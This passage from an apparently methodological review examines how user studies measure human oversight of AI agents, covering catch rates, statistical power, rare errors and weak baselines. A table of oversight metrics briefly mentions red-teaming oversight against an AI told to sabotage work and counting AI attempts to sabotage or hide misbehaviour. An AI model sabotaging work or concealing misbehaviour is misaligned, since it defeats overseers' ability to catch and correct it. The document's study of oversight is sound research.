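Several studies recorded time, but review time means little unless researchers also know how long the task would have taken without the agent. In the second Magentic-UI study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to estimate that time before each judgement. Such estimates are easy to collect, but nobody checked them by timing people doing the tasks without the agent.

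*Plan-Then-Execute* measured mental load with questionnaires. Dissanayake and colleagues also had participants fill in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, after every task, but they don't discuss the answers in their results.

Recovery is the largest gap. AGDebugger's users tried to rescue failed runs, but researchers did not test in any of the seven cases whether people could undo a harmful action an agent had already taken. Zhu and Cai point out that an agent that asks for approval after an irreversible step is only notifying the user. They also want to know how supervision changes when people are tired or oversee several agents at once. The planted command gave some evidence on long sessions. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study supervised three tasks at once, but nobody supervised a single task for comparison.

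The other list is for companies that use AI to do AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, and these six bear most directly on human oversight:

| Metric | What a company would record | Nearest attempt in the seven cases |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | How often its oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage the work | The planted command, which tested individual approvals outside real projects |
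| AI in high-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to each major decision, and who oversaw it | None |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing AI output and on other work | None (the usage logs time the agent) |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI output, sorted by the review it received and when they came to light | None |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Anthropic's study of flagged sessions, which counted harm of any origin |
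| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take, and with what approval | Auto-approval rates, which show users' settings and not company policy |

Chan and colleagues also distinguish oversight capacity, which is what an organisation could catch, from the oversight it achieves and the oversight it needs. User studies mostly measure capacity. The usage logs are meant to show the oversight people achieve, but they don't include the errors people missed. READY comes closest to estimating how much oversight is needed.

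Retrospectives would connect review with defects in real work, and Chan and colleagues expect them to take the most effort of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. The comparison could still mislead because teams presumably review their riskiest code most closely, so closely reviewed code might contain more defects even if the review worked well. Retrospectives also count only the defects that somebody has found. A company could deal with both problems by randomly assigning levels of review to a small sample of work, then having experts audit the whole sample. It would have to pay those experts and accept lighter review of some work that it would normally check closely.

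### How many people a study needs

Suppose a new interface raises the share of errors that people catch from 40% to 60%. This would be a large improvement, but a small study would probably fail to detect it. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the improvement is real, the study has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. If each person judges one wrong output, a standard formula for the number of people in each group is

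$$n = \frac{\left(z(0.975)\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z(0.8)\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here p₁ is 0.4, p₂ is 0.6, and p̄ is their average, 0.5. The function z is the same as in the formula for d′, so z(0.975) is 1.96 and z(0.8) is 0.84. The numerator is 1.97², or about 3.88. Dividing by 0.04 gives 97 people per group, or 194 in total. For a rise from 40% to 50%, each group would need 388 people.

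The third Magentic-UI study collected 24 judgements of wrong answers with each interface. If two groups of 24 people had each made one of those judgements, the study would have detected a rise from 40% to 60% only about 28% of the time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge the low power and report effect sizes with intervals. That is easy to do and more honest than reporting only "no significant difference", but it doesn't establish whether the interfaces differ.

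It is tempting to get the numbers up by having each person make many judgements. But someone who overlooks one estimated ticket price is likely to overlook the next, so a second judgement from the same person adds less information than a first judgement from somebody new. If each of several people makes m judgements, and any two judgements by one person have a correlation of ρ, then N judgements are worth about

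$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If twelve people in a group make eight judgements each, the 96 judgements carry less information than 96 independent ones, because judgements by the same person tend to be correlated. If that correlation, ρ, is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 56 independent judgements, and if it is 0.3, about 31. If each person's judgements were perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), they would be equivalent to only 12.

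The results of *Looks Fine to Me* give a rough idea of ρ. Of the 35 people with two usable silent-defect tasks, six fixed both defects, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither. The correlation is only about 0.1 after allowing for the general improvement between rounds, though with 35 pairs it could easily be zero or 0.4. Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for repeated judgements when they compared the rounds, and other researchers can do the same with almost no extra work.

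Having the same people use both interfaces requires fewer participants, because differences between people largely cancel out. If each person met four wrong outputs with each interface, ρ were 0.1, and the new interface helped everyone equally, a little over 20 people would be enough to detect the rise from 40% to 60%. But people learn from the errors they meet. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the success rate rose by more than 20 points from the first round to the second, which is more than the improvement this study would be looking for. Varying the order spreads this learning evenly over the two interfaces, but it doesn't return people to the state of mind they were in before they met the errors.

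The defects in a user study are a sample, just as the participants are. Treating the 71 silent-defect tasks as independent gives a 95% interval of about 28% to 51% for the share that people fixed. This interval describes how well other people might do on the same six defects. An estimate for other defects of the same general kind has to allow for the variation among the six, where success ranged from 8% to 75%. Treating the six success rates as the sample gives an interval of about 15% to 64%. Recruiting 1,000 more people wouldn't narrow this interval much, but using more defects would. Someone has to build each defect and check that it is silent. The pilot by Dissanayake and colleagues also didn't reveal how much the six differed in difficulty.

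### When errors are rare

Half the answers in the third Magentic-UI study were wrong, and a third of the agent's first drafts in *Looks Fine to Me* had silent defects. Researchers choose such high error rates because they learn little from correct outputs about how well people detect errors. Errors may be far rarer in ordinary work, in which case most of the outputs a reviewer flags as wrong can be correct.

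Take the hypothetical reviewer from earlier, who flags 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, and give that person 1,000 outputs:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Real errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| One third | 200 | 67 | 75% |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 6% |

The reviewer behaves the same way in every row. In a laboratory study where half the outputs are wrong, flagging looks like an excellent way to find errors. But at a 1% error rate, 99 of the 105 flags are false alarms.

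An easy remedy is to keep the study's high error rate, report the detection and false-alarm rates separately, and recalculate the results for the error rate of the real job. This assumes that people behave the same way when errors are rare, which there are good reasons to doubt.

Signal detection theory predicts that they shouldn't. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, and a missed error is k times as costly as a needless flag, the reviewer's losses are lowest when the threshold c is

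$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{k\,p}$$

For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 who considers a missed error and a needless flag equally bad, the best threshold catches 77% of errors when half the outputs are wrong, but only about 1% of errors when 1% of outputs are wrong. The reviewer is equally able in both cases, but when errors are that rare, nearly every suspicion would be mistaken, so it is best to accept almost everything. If a missed error is instead 20 times as bad as a needless flag, the best threshold at the 1% error rate catches about 38% of errors. Real reviewers don't calculate thresholds, but they may well learn from experience that their suspicions are usually wrong.

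The direct remedy is to make errors rare in the study, but this takes a lot of participants' time. Even if one output in 20 is wrong, a person has to review 20 outputs, on average, to judge one wrong output. If one in 100 is wrong, collecting 97 such judgements per group would take about 9,700 reviews. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study averaged just under four minutes per answer, so at that pace each group would need more than 600 hours.

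### Artificial tasks and staged interfaces

The task in an experiment can also differ from the one people do in real work. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues compared real decision tasks with proxy tasks, in which people use an explanation to predict what the AI will decide. Neither results on the proxy tasks nor ratings of trust and preference predicted how well people decided with the AI's help.

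Quizzes about traces are a milder example. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a tool for following long agent runs and a study in which eight people answered questions such as how the agent had divided its time. The quiz included directions to the relevant information so that unfamiliarity with the tools wouldn't add noise. This made it a reasonable test of looking things up, which is all that *AgentGUI* presents it as, but it can't show whether anyone would have thought to ask the right question.

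People may also put less effort into work that doesn't matter to them. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* explained, "These tasks felt low stakes", and said they would have checked a serious task more closely.

One remedy is to let participants bring their own work. In the study of *Atlas* (2026), a tool for making sense of an agent's research after it has finished, 14 people each submitted two research goals. The agent worked on each for 84 minutes on average, and participants reviewed one run in *Atlas* and the other in an ordinary workspace of chat and files. They presumably cared about the results and knew enough to criticise them. However, tasks that participants choose themselves are harder to compare. The runs contained 170 artifacts on average, such as retrieved papers, but the number varied greatly by topic, so one person's two runs could take very different amounts of work to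 review. Open research goals also have no answer key, so a researcher who wants to count missed errors has to hire an expert for every topic.

A related problem arises in Wizard-of-Oz studies, which designers often use to test a mock-up before building a tool, with people doing the software's job behind the scenes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their annotations by hand. For the three summary designs, they also took new screenshots where Magentic-UI had captured a page before it loaded or had cited text without scrolling down to it. This was a sensible way to compare ideas quickly, but it gave participants clearer evidence than the system had collected.

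Testing a working tool would avoid this, but a working tool takes much longer to build. If it fails, researchers also have to work out whether the design or the annotating model was at fault. Scoring the model's annotations separately, as the HANSEL team did with the pages its tool selected, helps them tell which.

### Who takes part and what they suspect

Many of these studies recruited colleagues. AGDebugger's participants worked at Microsoft, XAGEN's participants worked at the organisation that built it, and three of CowPilot's authors were its test users. Eight of the 12 people in the second Magentic-UI study had also taken part in the first, so they had already seen how the agent tended to go wrong.

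Colleagues are quick to recruit and need little training, but they may give kinder ratings, and they probably know more than most users about what agents get wrong. Studies that use colleagues therefore probably overestimate catch rates, though this is a guess, because none of these studies compared colleagues with outsiders. Recruiting outsiders takes money and time, and they have to learn the tool before they can give useful feedback. It would be cheaper to use colleagues to find confusing parts of the interface and save outsiders for the study that estimates a catch rate.

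Outsiders still know that they are in a study, and seeing one planted error may lead them to expect more. Planting only one error per person, as Anthropic did, avoids the second problem, but each participant then gives only one judgement, so each group needs at least 97 people.

Planting errors in ordinary work, as Lee did with fake cheating alerts, hides the test better. But it deceives employees about their own work, and someone must make sure that no planted error affects a real decision. Telling staff that occasional tests will happen is fairer but, like frequent canaries, may keep them unusually alert.

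### What a trust questionnaire leaves out

Questionnaires avoid most of these drawbacks. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a system that helps researchers write systematic literature reviews, which find and compare the studies on a question using a documented method. Its agents propose research questions and search terms, process the papers and draft a report. The researcher must approve the search, choose the papers and validate the report before the work counts as finished.

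Sixty-three people, mostly software engineering students and researchers, tried CoSLR for about 15 minutes and then answered a questionnaire. In it, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Of the 63, 22 (34.9%) answered 4 or 5, 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2.

Islam and colleagues asked participants about trust and concluded that about a third would accept unverified text despite the mandatory checkpoints. That may be true, but people often plan to check work they trust, as Chiatti and colleagues' video experiment showed.

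Islam and colleagues present the study as one of trust calibration, but like the PISTA study, it has no measure of whether people's trust in the output was justified.

The question about time only let participants say that CoSLR saved them less than 25% of their time, 25% to 50%, or more than 50%. They couldn't report that it saved no time or slowed them down, and none of them had finished a literature review with it. People who trusted the output more also expected larger savings (a correlation of 0.30). Islam and colleagues sensibly take this as a sign that the answers about time partly reflect a general attitude to AI. They also acknowledge that their study measured perceptions, not behaviour.

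The CoSLR study could have collected better evidence at its checkpoints. The software could have logged whether people opened the papers behind a claim before approving it, and the researchers could have planted one false claim in each report. This would have required longer sessions and someone to verify the rest of every report. Islam and colleagues suggest that future checkpoints might require users to open a cited source before the most consequential decisions. This might encourage checking, but the log would no longer measure it, because everyone would open the source whether or not they read it.

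### Baselines that are weak or no longer available

CoSLR's users had nothing to compare it with, so their favourable ratings may reflect having any help at all more than the value of its checkpoints. Other studies compare a new tool with the raw log or with a version of the tool that lacks its main features. These comparisons show whether the features help, but not whether a team should switch from what it already uses. *AgentGUI*'s comparison with the agent's own dashboard is fairer. A strong baseline makes an improvement smaller and therefore harder to detect, so the study also needs more participants.

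To find out whether an agent and a reviewer together do better than a person alone, researchers need some people to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that this is becoming difficult. In an earlier METR experiment, with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with newer tools. Developers named the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one.

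The results pointed towards a speedup. Ten developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable, chiefly because some developers and tasks were missing. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. AI probably helps those people and tasks most, so the estimates likely understate the benefit.

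In METR's study, some participants finished fewer of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, so The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* overstates the problem when it says METR could not repeat the experiment. It says METR published a survey in May 2026 instead.

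METR lists several ways to redesign the work, and each gives something up:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules, but they cost more per hour.
- Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones they dread, but the tasks would no longer be their own.
- Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also reduce the selection of tasks. More people would probably refuse, though, and the study would have less power.
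- Questionnaires and usage data require nobody to give up AI, but self-reports can be badly wrong and usage data lacks a comparison group.

A study of oversight can lose participants in much the same way as METR's study of speed, and Chiatti and colleagues' study probably did. If a study compares two ways of reviewing AI output, nobody has to work without AI, but the comparison can't show whether either way is better than doing the job oneself.

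### Agents that vary and models that change

When participants run an agent live, its errors can vary from one participant to the next. In the first Magentic-UI study, the agent estimated a missing price for a child's ticket in six of the 12 aquarium runs, so only half the participants had that error to find. Showing everyone the same recorded run solves this, but that run may be unusual in a way that favours one interface.

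*AgentGUI*'s study used two recordings of each of its two tasks for this reason, and two people saw each recording in each interface. Using more than one recording per task is good practice, but two people are too few to show whether an interface helps with one recording and not another. A study with more recordings would need more participants. Recordings also can't be used to study how people step in during a run, because a recorded agent can't respond.

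Models change between studies as well as between runs. The second Magentic-UI study showed runs by GPT-4o and the third showed runs by GPT-5, so one can't attribute a difference in their results to the new interface alone. *Plan-Then-Execute* used a model that was already old when the paper came out. Islam and colleagues collected their answers in October and November 2025 and published them in September 2026.

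A newer model may make fewer or different errors, and either change could affect how well people catch them. Chatrath and colleagues warn that a READY result may not hold if the agent's behaviour changes materially. Zhu and Cai recommend that every evaluation report the exact model, its prompts and tools, the number of repeated trials, and how often people intervened. These details let others see what has changed since the evaluation, but they don't show whether its result still holds.

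To keep a user study's results current, researchers would have to publish their tasks, recordings and answer keys, then repeat a small part of the study when the model changes. Published tasks can end up in the training data of later models, which would make the agent look better on those tasks than on new work. Results about people may stay valid longer than results about a particular agent, especially if researchers report how often people catch each type of error.

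### A study that combines the remedies

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new review screen helps people catch more of an agent's errors. It could recruit 194 outsiders who do this kind of work and randomly assign half to the new screen and half to the best screen already available. Each person would review 20 recorded outputs, one of them wrong, and correct anything they thought needed it.

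The wrong outputs would come from about 30 different real failures, spread over several runs, so that no single error could decide the result. Both groups would see the same outputs. Experts would verify all the correct ones, because each group would judge correct outputs more than 1,800 times, enough for a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. The researchers would also record time spent, final accuracy and any damage to correct work. They would ask about trust and workload only at the end, to avoid arousing suspicion.

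At the pace of the third Magentic-UI study, the 20 reviews would take about 76 minutes per person, or 245 hours altogether. Paying participants would cost about $12,000 at METR's lower rate or $37,000 at its higher one, not including the cost of the experts. A study of this size would probably detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of errors caught, but not a rise from 40% to 50%.

Some of the remedies can't go into the same study:

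- Rare errors and unsuspecting participants call for one error per person, which rules out the cheaper design where about 20 people each meet eight.
- People care most about their own work, but planted errors and answer keys are much easier to prepare for fixed tasks.
- Recorded runs give everyone the same evidence, but nobody can correct an agent that has already finished.
- A large study with outsiders and expert checks takes longer to organise, so the model is more likely to be out of date when the results appear.

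The choice depends on what the result is for. A design team that only needs to know which of two screens is better can probably use the cheaper study, because participants' extra suspicion affects both screens. A company deciding whether human approval is enough protection against a dangerous action needs a realistic catch rate, so the errors must be rare and reviewers must not expect them. Afterwards, the company could plant occasional errors in staff's real work, with their knowledge, and have experts audit a random sample of what staff accept.
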